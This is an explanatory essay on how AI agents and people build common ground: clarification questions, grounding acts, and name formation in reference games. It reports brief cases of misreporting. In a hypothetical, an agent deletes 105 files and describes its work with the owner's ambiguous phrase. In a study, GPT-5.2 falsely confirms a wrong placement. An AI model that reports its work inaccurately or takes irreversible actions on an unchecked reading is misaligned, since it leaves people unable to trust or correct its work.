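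Communication probably takes less effort when partners represent the task similarly, but there is little direct evidence from people working with machines. Li and Song (2025) report in *Co-Alignment* that success in a navigation task rose from 70.3% to 85.5% when two partners adapted to each other, partly through a component that mapped one partner's representation onto the other's. But the "human" partner was simulated. The comparison system also lacked both the mapping and two other components, one for developing a shared code and one for giving guidance, so the gain can't be credited to the mapping alone.

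Bobu and colleagues suggest a practical way for the person and the robot to both know where their representations match and where they differ. The robot shows the person examples, each labelled with its current estimate of the person's features. In the folder example, the agent could list twenty files and guess whether the person needs each one for the auditors. If the person corrects three guesses and mentions the grant report, the agent gains a feature it lacked, and the person learns which seventeen guesses were already right.

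## How understanding is checked and repaired in conversation

Suppose the owner of the project folder tells the agent that reviewers will look at the folder on Friday and asks it to clear out the old versions. The owner means the duplicates from the synchronisation fault, not the earlier drafts.

The agent first shows what it has understood by replying that it will sort the folder so that the reviewers can find the final documents by Friday. This lets the owner see that the agent understood the deadline and the purpose. The agent then asks whether to delete only the 60 duplicates or the 45 earlier drafts as well. The owner answers that the drafts must stay because they show who changed what. The agent repeats that it will delete the 60 duplicates and leave the drafts alone. Once the owner tells it to go ahead, both have accepted the same reading of "old versions".

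Without the check, the agent deletes all 105 files and reports that it has cleared out the old versions. The owner sees a tidy folder and says thank you. Both now have some evidence of understanding, but it is misleading because the agent's report reuses the owner's ambiguous phrase. Neither notices the mistake until two weeks later, when an auditor asks who changed the travel budget. One sentence would have fixed the misunderstanding before the deletion, but now someone has to search through backups, if there are any. For this reason, Jokinen and Traum (2026), in *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, advise correcting mistakes as early in a conversation as possible.

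### Grounding acts

A program that takes part in such an exchange has to track what is still unsettled after every message. Clark and Brennan's two phases are of limited help here, because it is often clear only later in the conversation when acceptance ended. The computer scientist David Traum, working at first with Elizabeth Hinkelman in 1992, therefore divided grounding into acts that a program could recognise and produce. A speaker can initiate a piece of content, continue it or cancel it. The listener can acknowledge it or request a repair, which either party can make. A speaker who is unsure can request an acknowledgement.

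In the folder exchange, the owner's request is the initiating act. The agent acknowledges part of it by restating the purpose, and requests a repair by asking about the drafts. The owner's answer makes the repair, and the agent repeats the answer to acknowledge it. A program can keep a record for each piece of content and update it after each act. The deadline counts as grounded after the agent's first reply, while "old versions" remains ungrounded for three more messages.

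Jokinen and Traum also list degrees of groundedness. Content is "accessible" once somebody has put it forward, and "misunderstood" after a request for repair. An "OK" raises it to "agreed-signal", and repeating the content back raises it to "agreed-content". A program could use these degrees to apply the grounding criterion as a rule, such as waiting for "agreed-content" before deleting anything.

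### The grounding gap in early chatbots

Early chatbots made few of these moves. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with people in three kinds of conversation: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade somebody to give to charity. They took 100 conversations of each kind. Before each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the model the conversation so far and had it write the next message, so the person and the model were replying to the same history.

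The researchers looked for three acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. A clarifying question is about what the other person has already said, while a follow-up question asks for more information. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and GPT-4 labelled the rest using a prompt with examples. On conversations set aside for testing, GPT-4's labels scored 0.89 against the hand labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

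The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In emotional support conversations, 28% of people's messages contained a follow-up question and 3% a clarifying one, compared with 11% and none of the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the model scored 12 for agreement with the original supporter about when to ask a follow-up question. Other people scored 36 on the same exercise, so people also disagree a good deal about when to ask.

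To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in the usual two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate example answers, which had no measurable effect on how well its grounding acts matched people's. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers in which a rater had preferred one to the other. The match got worse as this second stage went on, with an average correlation of −0.79 between the amount of training and how well the acts matched.

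After the second stage, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, down from 20%) but acknowledged more often (19%, up from 12%). The common summary of this result, that preference training makes models ask less, is therefore only partly right. Evidence that grounding acts became less frequent is clearer in a family of Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The drop was 7% or 12%, depending on the training method.

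This probably happens because raters judge single replies without seeing what follows. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the folder request, one that gives a complete plan and one that asks what "old versions" means. The plan looks more helpful, and the rater never finds out about the auditor. In the preference data for Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the count includes every kind of question and the preferred answers may have been better in other ways.

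### What chat logs show

Two years later, in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models that users had agreed to share. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages.

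The researchers report that language models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. But the humans in this comparison were the users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2%. Human and machine assistants differed much more in what the researchers call overresponse, which means giving more than the user reasonably asked for. Models did this in 45% of their messages and human assistants in 5%. A long answer that covers several readings can partly replace a clarifying question, but the user then has to find the right part.

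Failures also tended to recur. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages already showed a failure, for example by repairing or rewording an earlier request. After such a message, the chance that the next one would also be a repair or rewording rose to 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early failure therefore predicts later ones, but it may not cause them. Some requests are hard, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on it again.

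Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, Rifts, from about 1,740 opening requests in the WildChat logs. They trained a small model to predict from a request alone whether the user would go on to repair, clarify, follow up or do none of these, then selected the requests with the most confident predictions. A tested model scores a point for asking the right kind of question when the user was likely to repair, clarify or follow up, and for asking nothing otherwise.

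Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the rest. About a quarter of the requests needed no question, so a model that never asked one would score around 25%. The low average therefore mostly reflects the models' habit of not asking. When the researchers used their predictor to tell a small Llama model when to ask, its score rose to 54%.

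The benchmark's standard for a right answer is open to dispute, though. The predictor was only modestly better than chance on ordinary requests, scoring 0.61 where guessing scores 0.5. The benchmark treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that calls for clarification, but many people would be happier with a list of common causes. The improved Llama model also had an advantage, because the same kind of predictor had chosen the test.

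### Do newer models ask?

A model that can recognise an ambiguous question may still not ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When ten models were asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when they were asked for answers.

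The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and the researchers told them to answer directly in the second condition. The models were also old by 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the newest). For work with agents, it is more useful to know that the models asked even fewer clarifying questions when the researchers supplied Wikipedia passages. An agent with a whole folder to read may similarly take the amount of material as a sign that it has what it needs.

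More recent agents ask many more questions, at least when they have an obvious way to do so. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took long tasks that agents could usually complete and removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. The table gives results for three of the models on two sets of tasks. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

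| Model | Using online tools: attempts with a question | Success without and with the question tool | Repairing code: attempts with a question | Success without and with the question tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

These rates aren't comparable with the 2% in the chat logs, because most of the tasks had a damaging gap and the tool itself suggests that questions are welcome. But they do show that the general claim that models don't ask is out of date. The same model can ask in most attempts at one kind of work and hardly ever in another. Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than missing wording. An agent that reads "the file" often picks one confidently, whereas a complete gap is easier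 to notice. "Old versions" can mislead an agent in the same way.

There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, though this doesn't show whether it asked the right questions.

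### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent estimates a 90% chance that the owner wants the 45 drafts deleted. If it deletes them and is wrong, the owner will spend about 240 minutes recovering them. Deleting them without asking therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. Answering a question takes the owner about 2 minutes, including the time to return to other work. If the answer settles the matter, asking saves 22 minutes on average.

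In general, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the most likely reading is wrong, *L* is the time lost if it is, and *c* is the time it takes to ask. If a wrong reading would waste 240 minutes and asking takes 2, the agent should ask whenever *p* is above 1/120 (about 0.8%). For a file name that the owner could change back in one minute, the expected loss is at most one minute, so the agent should choose a name and carry on.

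An answer may not settle the matter, because the owner might misread the question or not know what the drafts contain. If the chance of a useful answer is only 50%, the expected loss after asking is 2 + 0.5 × 24 = 14 minutes. That is still better than 24, but making the question easier to answer, for example by showing two of the drafts, would be better still.

The agent may also have a safer option than acting on the most likely reading, such as moving the drafts to a separate folder. If the owner wanted them gone, deleting that folder takes 1 minute, and if the owner wanted to keep them, finding them takes 5. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking. So the agent should compare asking with the best thing it could do without asking. When it can easily undo an action, that will often be to act and then show the result.

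When a reference is ambiguous, people seem to act first and then check whether they understood. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a version of the game Minecraft in which one player describes a structure and another builds it. Specialists had marked 16 ambiguous references to objects, such as "the red end" of a row with two red ends. The builders didn't query any of them. They placed the blocks and asked "like that?", and their other questions were mostly about missing details, such as the colour. Llama 3.3, a language model in the builder's position, asked a relevant question about five of the 16, but its instructions told it to ask when something was unclear.

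Blocks are easy to move, so the builders' habit usually caused little extra work. It caused more when one of them misread "the same thing on the other side" and had to rebuild a large part of the structure. The same habit would do more harm in an agent that was deleting files.

The drawbacks of asking are hard to measure in minutes. Pu and colleagues list the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when questions become excessive, but leave weighing these against the value of the answer to later work. They did test whether an agent adjusts to what it is told about the user's availability. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7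 points. The extra 142 questions therefore helped, but much less than the first 124.

Too many questions can cancel the benefit of delegating the work. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any, according to another model that Pu and colleagues used to judge the agents' questions. Asking people to confirm what they have already settled is also wasteful, and a question may change how carefully the person checks the result. Shaikh and his colleagues warn in both papers that questions can also lead people to disclose sensitive information that the task doesn't need.

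### Training for the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask questions. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of its messages in emotional support, well above the human 28%, but their timing matched people's only slightly better. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found the same problem using newer testing methods. Models that were only prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

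*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changes the training reward so that each reply is judged by how the whole conversation goes. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user, and the two models continue the conversation for a few turns. The training program then scores the whole conversation, adding points for task success and engagement and subtracting some for length. The reward for the original reply is the average score over several of these simulated continuations.

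Suppose the folder agent deletes everything at once, and four out of ten simulated conversations end with the right files in place, for an average score of 0.4. If it asks first, nine out of ten do, and the average is 0.8 after a penalty of 0.1 for the extra messages. Training then favours asking, even though the question itself doesn't tidy the folder.

Wu and colleagues give a real example that also supports the single-reply explanation of the grounding gap. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also changed the text to lower case and dropped common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another asked about the user's preferences first. A language model that judged only how helpful the immediate reply was rated the code higher, while the reward based on simulated conversations was much higher for the question.

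They trained a small Llama model in this way and compared it with the original and with a version simply prompted to ask questions. On average, the trained model's task performance was 18.5% higher in relative terms than that of the better of the other two. The absolute gains were modest. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The stronger evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original and spent 10.4% less time. People took longer with the prompted model than with the trained one, and one participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model also sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On questions from a different source, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from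 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

Later work has tried to teach models to be more selective about when they ask questions. Li and colleagues use one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another for how much the user's reply helps. They calculate the second by comparing the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer with and without the reply. If the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, this reward is based on the fourfold increase, and if the probability doesn't change, the reward is zero.

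*Asking What Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming tasks, rewarding questions that are relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The resulting small model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The users were simulated, so we can only guess how much patience this would save real people, but getting the same result with fewer questions is the right goal. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a method that asks for clarification on about 86% of vague requests and makes the right decision on 84% of all requests, vague and clear. Other methods in the comparison asked about as often but made the right decision much less often, so how often a model asks is a poor measure of how well it asks.

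### When people don't repair

An agent that misses an ambiguity depends on the person to notice it and say so. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) asked 32 Hungarian university students to chat in English with BlenderBot, an older system from Meta, on three consecutive days. They analysed the 96 conversations turn by turn.

Many students left when the chatbot contradicted itself or lost track of the conversation, often without pointing out the problem. One of them named Juventus, the Italian football club, as a favourite team. The chatbot replied that Juventus was its own favourite in the National Football League, an American league for a different sport. The student answered "Yes" and ended the conversation after the chatbot's next message. A system that detects acknowledgements would count that "Yes" as acceptance.

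Other students made more effort. One asked repeatedly whether the chatbot liked snakes and lived in an apartment, and gave up after several contradictory answers. Another dropped ironic hints that the conversation was boring. The chatbot missed the hints but changed the subject when asked outright. Dombi and colleagues think conversations went better when people adjusted to what the chatbot could follow. However, nothing depended on the outcome, so leaving was easy. The study also had no human partners for comparison, so it can't show that the students would have been more patient with a person.

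In an experiment published in 2016, the psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie had everyone talk to the same chatbot, Cleverbot. Some people read its words on a screen while others heard a person speak them aloud, and only some knew in advance that a program had produced them. People tried to repair misunderstandings less often when they knew the words came from a program, and also when they read them on a screen.

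The chat logs seem to show the opposite. Shaikh and colleagues found repairs in 18% of users' messages to language models, but in only 3% of their messages to human assistants. This finding is compatible with the earlier one, because the models may have given users much more to repair. Users of WildChat and Bing Chat also tended to want something from the conversation, unlike most people chatting with Cleverbot. Even so, many abandoned the conversation instead of repairing it. Among returning WildChat users, about 11% of sessions were new attempts at a request from the previous half hour.

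A user's silence or brief "yes" is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood. The folder agent would get better evidence by listing the 105 files it is about to delete, with the drafts grouped separately, because an owner who glances at the list is likely to see the mistake.

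## Whether people and models come to share names for things

People who repeatedly discuss the same thing tend to shorten its name. In the first week, the owner of a project folder might write "the spreadsheets that the grant report cites, including the old ones". By the third week, a colleague who has followed the conversation needs only "the audit set", though a newcomer would have to ask what it means. If an agent also starts to say "the audit set" and acts on the right 30 files, that seems to be better evidence of common ground than if it only replies "understood". Researchers disagree about how much an agent's use of the shorter name proves, and most of their evidence comes from a laboratory game.

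### The repeated reference game

In the game Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs used in 1986, two people have identical sets of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One person, the director, describes the figures one at a time, and the other, the matcher, tries to put their own set in the same order without seeing the director's arrangement. The pair then plays again with the same figures in a new order. The figures have no standard names, so a director might begin with "lady facing right, diamond head", but after a few rounds "the ice skater" may be enough.

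When descriptions get shorter, keep some of the same words and still lead to the right figure, the partners are probably relying on what they settled in earlier rounds. Shorter descriptions or correct matches alone are weaker evidence, because the director could be bored or could have given a long and careful description.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact in 1996. A pact covers how particular partners see a thing as well as what they call it, and it belongs to those partners, unlike a convention such as "dog", which everyone who speaks the language shares. Bingham explains in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) that a name settled with one partner can slow down or confuse another. Pacts also seem to be more than lists of labels, since *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to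 undiscussed objects* (2025), a study of 163 human pairs, found that they extend to figures the partners have never discussed.

To measure whether partners keep the same words, researchers calculate lexical overlap. If W₁ is the collection of content words in the first round's description of an object, W₂ the collection in the second round's, and so on, the overlap in round *i* is

overlapᵢ = |Wᵢ₋₁ ∩ Wᵢ| / |Wᵢ|

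Suppose a director first says "the tall dark round basket with the thick handle", which has six content words. In the second round, the director shortens this to "the dark basket with the thick handle". All four content words appeared before, so the overlap is 4/4, or 1. In the third round, the director says "the dark bucket", and the overlap falls to 1/2 because "bucket" is new. A director who kept repeating the first description would also score 1, so overlap is evidence of a pact only if the descriptions also get shorter.

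### GPT-5.2 and the baskets

The fullest comparison of people and a current kind of model is *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). An LVLM is a large model that handles both pictures and text, and the one tested was GPT-5.2. The study used photographs of baskets, which are harder to name than tangrams because they seldom look like anything else. The director described 12 baskets, and the matcher picked them from a set of 18. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds by text chat, with fixed roles and no limit on messages. The table shows the results for the four kinds of pair. The last column counts only the words that describe baskets, added up over all 12.

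| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds | Average change in descriptive words per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | Rose from about 80% to over 90% | −37 |
| AI and AI | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% | −2 (not significant) |
| AI and human | 17 | Began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round | −37 |
| Human and AI | 22 | Began lowest of all and did not improve | −32 |

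The human pairs behaved as expected from earlier studies. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, with the matcher supplying some of the words. Another pair referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", relying on their shared history.

The AI pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and about as many in the last. Their overlap was always at least 60%, but this came from repeating long descriptions. AI matchers repeated the director's description in full and often asked for confirmation, where a human matcher would type "done".

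When people directed the model, they did most of the adapting. One person described a rabbit-shaped basket, and the model asked whether it was the one with "little feet". The person mentioned the feet from then on. By the fourth round, the person had shortened the description to a front-facing rabbit with feet, but the model again mentioned the red eyes when it confirmed.

The results were worst when the model directed a person. Its descriptions got shorter, but it kept introducing new words, and overlap fell in the third and fourth rounds. It also sometimes described baskets in the wrong order. In one game, a person worked hard for two rounds to tell two similar baskets apart, and placed the right one each time. In the third round the model described a different basket altogether, and in the fourth it described one the person had already placed. When the person pointed this out, the model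 answered "got it" and said the placement was correct. Such an acknowledgement is worse than none because it ends a repair that the person was right to start.

People noticed the difference and rated the model lower than human partners on qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability. The model's average ratings were 2.1 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 for human partners.

### How far the conclusion holds

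Zeng and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". In the main experiment, they switched off the model's reasoning, which it can do before it answers, so that it would reply at a conversational pace. They also tested AI pairs with reasoning on, though only once or twice at each setting. In the fourth round, these pairs scored 92% with low reasoning, 92% with medium and 100% with high, compared with 77% in the main experiment.

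The researchers dismiss these runs because accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round. But a score of 92% means one wrong basket out of 12, so the pairs had almost no room to improve, and one of them started at 100%. A couple of games can't show that reasoning solves the problem, but they give some reason to doubt that the fall in accuracy showed a general inability. The better argument for the researchers' conclusion is that the messages stayed long even with reasoning on.

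Memory may also have contributed to the fall. A human player remembers roughly what the baskets in the last round looked like. The model had a transcript of the earlier rounds but no longer had the pictures, so it could read its old descriptions but not see what they described. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), kept the earlier pictures in the model's input, with right and wrong matches marked. The researchers ran 40 games between AI pairs, half with GPT-5.2 and half with the newer GPT-5.5. Accuracy stayed high throughout, but they had made other changes too, so the pictures may not fully explain the result.

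The length of the descriptions depended on the instructions. Half the pairs received a general instruction to be concise but informative. In these pairs, GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710, and neither shortened its messages much over five rounds. The other pairs received explicit instructions to use one or two words in later rounds, which cut the word count by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, the average description fell from about five words to under three, every word in the last round came from the round before, and accuracy was 97.5%. Some of its names, such as "bunny red eye", resembled names a human pair might use.

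So models of this generation can produce and use short, stable names, but they don't seem to infer from the situation that they should. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as the form of the answer, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference in results. Labs have since released stronger models.

### Why mixed pairs do worse

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether telling models to be brief also helps them work with people, as it should if their only difficulty is that they talk too much. The experiment used tangrams and GPT-5, with reasoning set to low. Partners took turns as director over five rounds of ten figures. The matcher could only choose a figure, and both partners then learned whether the choice was right.

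Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% while their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. AI pairs improved from 56% to 99% by the fourth round, but their messages only shrank from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at about the same level as the AI pairs but reached only about 70% by the last round. The AI pairs' low start shows that GPT-5's descriptions were not obvious even to another copy of GPT-5, and that the two copies learned something during the game.

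People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as a dancer, while GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages to people then became as short as a person's, and more than half of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy improved slightly, but both accuracy and overlap remained well below those of human pairs.

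Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need some shared way of interpreting the figures before they can form names for them, and that forming such names is an ability of a pair, not of an individual. For example, "leaping dancer" is a useful name only if both partners can see the dancer. This fits the earlier evidence that people and models can group the same pictures differently. Zeng and colleagues' results also offer some support, since pairs of different models did worse than pairs of the same model. GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 finished between 8% and 63%, though again in only one or two games each.

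A simpler explanation is that the matcher couldn't ask questions. A person and a model probably need to negotiate, even if two copies of one model may manage without questions. Zeng's mixed pairs could negotiate and also did badly, but the model in those games had no reasoning. Nobody seems to have combined free conversation, reasoning and a full visual memory in games between people and models, the combination that matters most for ordinary use.

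### Does it matter who the partner is?

Two people describing the same picture will use some of the same words even if they have never met. To find out how much of the overlap comes from a shared history, researchers need to remove the history and keep everything else the same. Keysar proposed a similar test for human common ground.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, did this by recombining old games. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair that described the same figure at a similar stage. In these "pseudo-pairs", both speakers had experience with the figure but had not played together. The researchers then looked for turns containing wording that both members of a pair had used. If that wording came from pacts, it should be much rarer in pseudo-pairs than in real pairs.

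In 42 real human pairs, about one turn in five contained shared wording, and the odds of this were nearly seven times as high as in the pseudo-pairs. For 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real pairs and pseudo-pairs. People might end up with "the batman", while an agent would write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". Late in a session, human pairs used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, and the agents used about 90%. The agents had reasoning set to high and kept the earlier pictures in memory, so neither is enough to make a model shorten its descriptions.

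The comparison of real pairs and pseudo-pairs is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems. Their turns averaged 59 words or word-pieces, compared with 7 for people, and a turn counted if it contained any shared wording. At that length, almost every turn would count whether or not the agents had formed pacts. The rate was already 98% without a shared history, so a shared history could hardly raise it. A finer measure, of how much wording a pair reused in each round, showed a small difference between real agent pairs and pseudo-pairs.

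The agents also had fewer chances to form pacts. Their games ended as soon as one of them gave away a label it was supposed to keep secret, so a given figure came up only 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 for people. Swapping one copy of GPT-5 for another is also a much smaller change than swapping one person for another. The study does show that high overlap between agents is not evidence of a pact. To find out whether agents can form pacts, researchers would have to repeat the test with agents that keep their descriptions short.

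### Training models to shorten names

People have a reason to be brief because talking and listening take effort, but a language model has one only if its training provides it. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) provided one by having a small Gemma model play the game with a second model. At each turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the target picture, and the listener guessed from each. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over longer descriptions and those that led to a wrong guess.

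This rule doesn't compare descriptions with earlier ones, so it doesn't directly make the model shorten names over time. But a short description is more likely to work once the listener has seen what earlier ones referred to. The model can therefore learn to use longer descriptions early in a game and shorter ones later.

The researchers then tested the trained speaker with human listeners. Over the course of a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People responded faster to this speaker than to one trained for success alone, whose messages became 7% longer over a game with photographs. A speaker trained for brevity alone produced short messages, but a simulated listener guessed almost at random from them.

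In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on human examples instead of a reward for success. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention in full and later refer to more briefly. About 11,000 training examples taught a model to prefer the shorter form at a later mention, and about 10,000 taught it to keep the full form at the first. Without the second set, it might have used short names before anyone could know what they meant. In a word-guessing game with an AI listener, a trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and a Llama model by 14%. People shortened their messages to about 17 characters.

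Both methods teach a useful habit, but neither study tested whether the model adjusts it when its partner changes. The scripts teach a model to notice whether something has come up before, which is different from noticing whether the current listener was there at the time. An agent that has learned only to notice earlier mentions might write "the audit set" to a colleague who joined the project yesterday.

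### Real and imitated common ground

When GPT-5.5 says "bunny red eye" and its partner picks the right basket, the result can support either the view that they share a name for the basket or the view that they only act as if they do.

Those who think common ground takes more than successful coordination can appeal to the requirement of mutual belief, as Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) do in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*. A system that copies "bunny red eye" from its transcript may have no beliefs about its partner. More generally, Connolly argues in *Conversations with Chatbots* that theories of conversation rely on speakers having intentions, beliefs and knowledge, but that nothing about how chatbots are built gives us good reason to think they have them.

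*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) looks at speakers' intentions. On the usual philosophical accounts, a speaker intends to express some proposition and, having formed that intention, stops considering options that conflict with it. Chatbots seem instead to have learned to choose whichever output scores best. The paper still holds that their output is meaningful, so a system's words might mean something even if it lacks the intentions that these accounts require.

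Another argument doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. In their follow-up, Zeng and colleagues point out that a shortened name between people is a sign that they have settled on a perspective both can rely on. If a model shortens names because its instructions say so, the shortened name is much weaker evidence of a shared perspective. The person may assume an understanding that isn't there and stop checking.

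On the other side, *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) uses "common ground" with machines to mean operational alignment, without requiring similar thoughts or experiences. This definition is appealing in practice because the folder's owner can't inspect an agent's or a colleague's beliefs but can see whether asking for "the audit set" gets the right files. It is also unclear how often people meet the stricter standard. Jones and colleagues review theories on which people converge on names through simpler processes, such as repeating words they have just heard or favouring the ones used most often. If one of those theories is right, a test that requires reasoning about what the partner believes would disqualify many human conversations.

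Task success is too weak a test of common ground, though. GPT-5 agents matched 95% of tangrams by describing each one exhaustively, which requires almost no shared history. Imai and colleagues report a worse case, from a game in which two players work out which photographs they both have. GPT-4.1, an older model, tended to copy its partner's answers, which raised its score whenever the correct answers happened to be the same for both players. Judging common ground by action therefore requires checking whether the action changes in the right way when the history or the partner changes.

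### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose a person, Carla, and an agent have agreed to call one basket "the scary rodent", and then a newcomer, Dev, joins. The agent has the same transcript whether it is talking to Carla or to Dev, so only the common ground differs. If it merely reuses names from the transcript, it will say "the scary rodent" to both. If it keeps track of who was there, it will give Dev a full description and go back to the short name when Carla returns.

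*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence from a storytelling game. Stronger models used context they shared with a partner to give less obvious clues, and scored better against players who lacked that context. But the researchers had told the models who shared the context, and working that out from the conversation is harder.

An agent could still pass by following a simple rule, such as using short names with anyone who appears in the transcript. A second test would need to vary what Carla believes about the agent. Say they have agreed that "the dark one" means basket 3, and Carla then sends a note changing the meaning to basket 7. The agent always receives the note, but in half the games Carla gets a false notice that it never arrived, and the agent sees that notice too. She then asks for "the dark one". She means basket 7 if she thinks the note arrived, and basket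 3 if she thinks it didn't, since as far as she knows the agent hasn't heard of the change.

An agent that goes by the latest definition will always choose basket 7. To get both cases right, it has to represent what Carla thinks the agent knows, as Bob would have to do for Ann in the story of the two newspaper editions. The experiment should also include human matchers, because they may fail too. If they do, the strict standard is an ideal that people rarely meet, and it would be odd to hold only machines to it.

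In ordinary work, designers can avoid some of this guesswork by keeping a record of names where both sides can see it. Bingham built a matcher that sorts possible meanings into settled, under negotiation and ruled out. It only takes the listener's role, and its first choice from a single description is right 42% of the time. But an agent could keep the same kind of list, with "the audit set" and its 30 files under settled names and "old versions" under negotiation. If the owner and the agent each know that the other uses the list, it gives them a basis for common ground without having to settle what the agent believes. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) similarly treats the handling of context and common ground as a basis for judging developers' design choices.

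Even if an agent passed both tests, part of the philosophical dispute would remain open. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) distinguishes interactional reciprocity, in which each contribution shapes the next, from subjective and normative reciprocity, which requires a party that can be responsible for what it says. The experiment with Carla tests only the interactional kind. If a colleague agrees on what "the audit set" means and then deletes it, the owner can hold the colleague to that agreement. An agent that did the same could say it was wrong and restore the files, but that wouldn't show it was ever responsible for keeping the agreement.

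## Instruction: telling the system what to do

The owner of the project folder could have avoided the confusion over "old versions" by writing "delete the duplicates". But that instruction gives only an action and the kind of file to apply it to. The owner would still leave the rest to common ground, including at least one assumption about each of the four things the owner and the system need to share.

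| What they need to share | What the owner assumes without saying so | What may happen if the agent doesn't share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Nobody is working in any of the copies. | The agent deletes the copy that holds a colleague's latest changes. |
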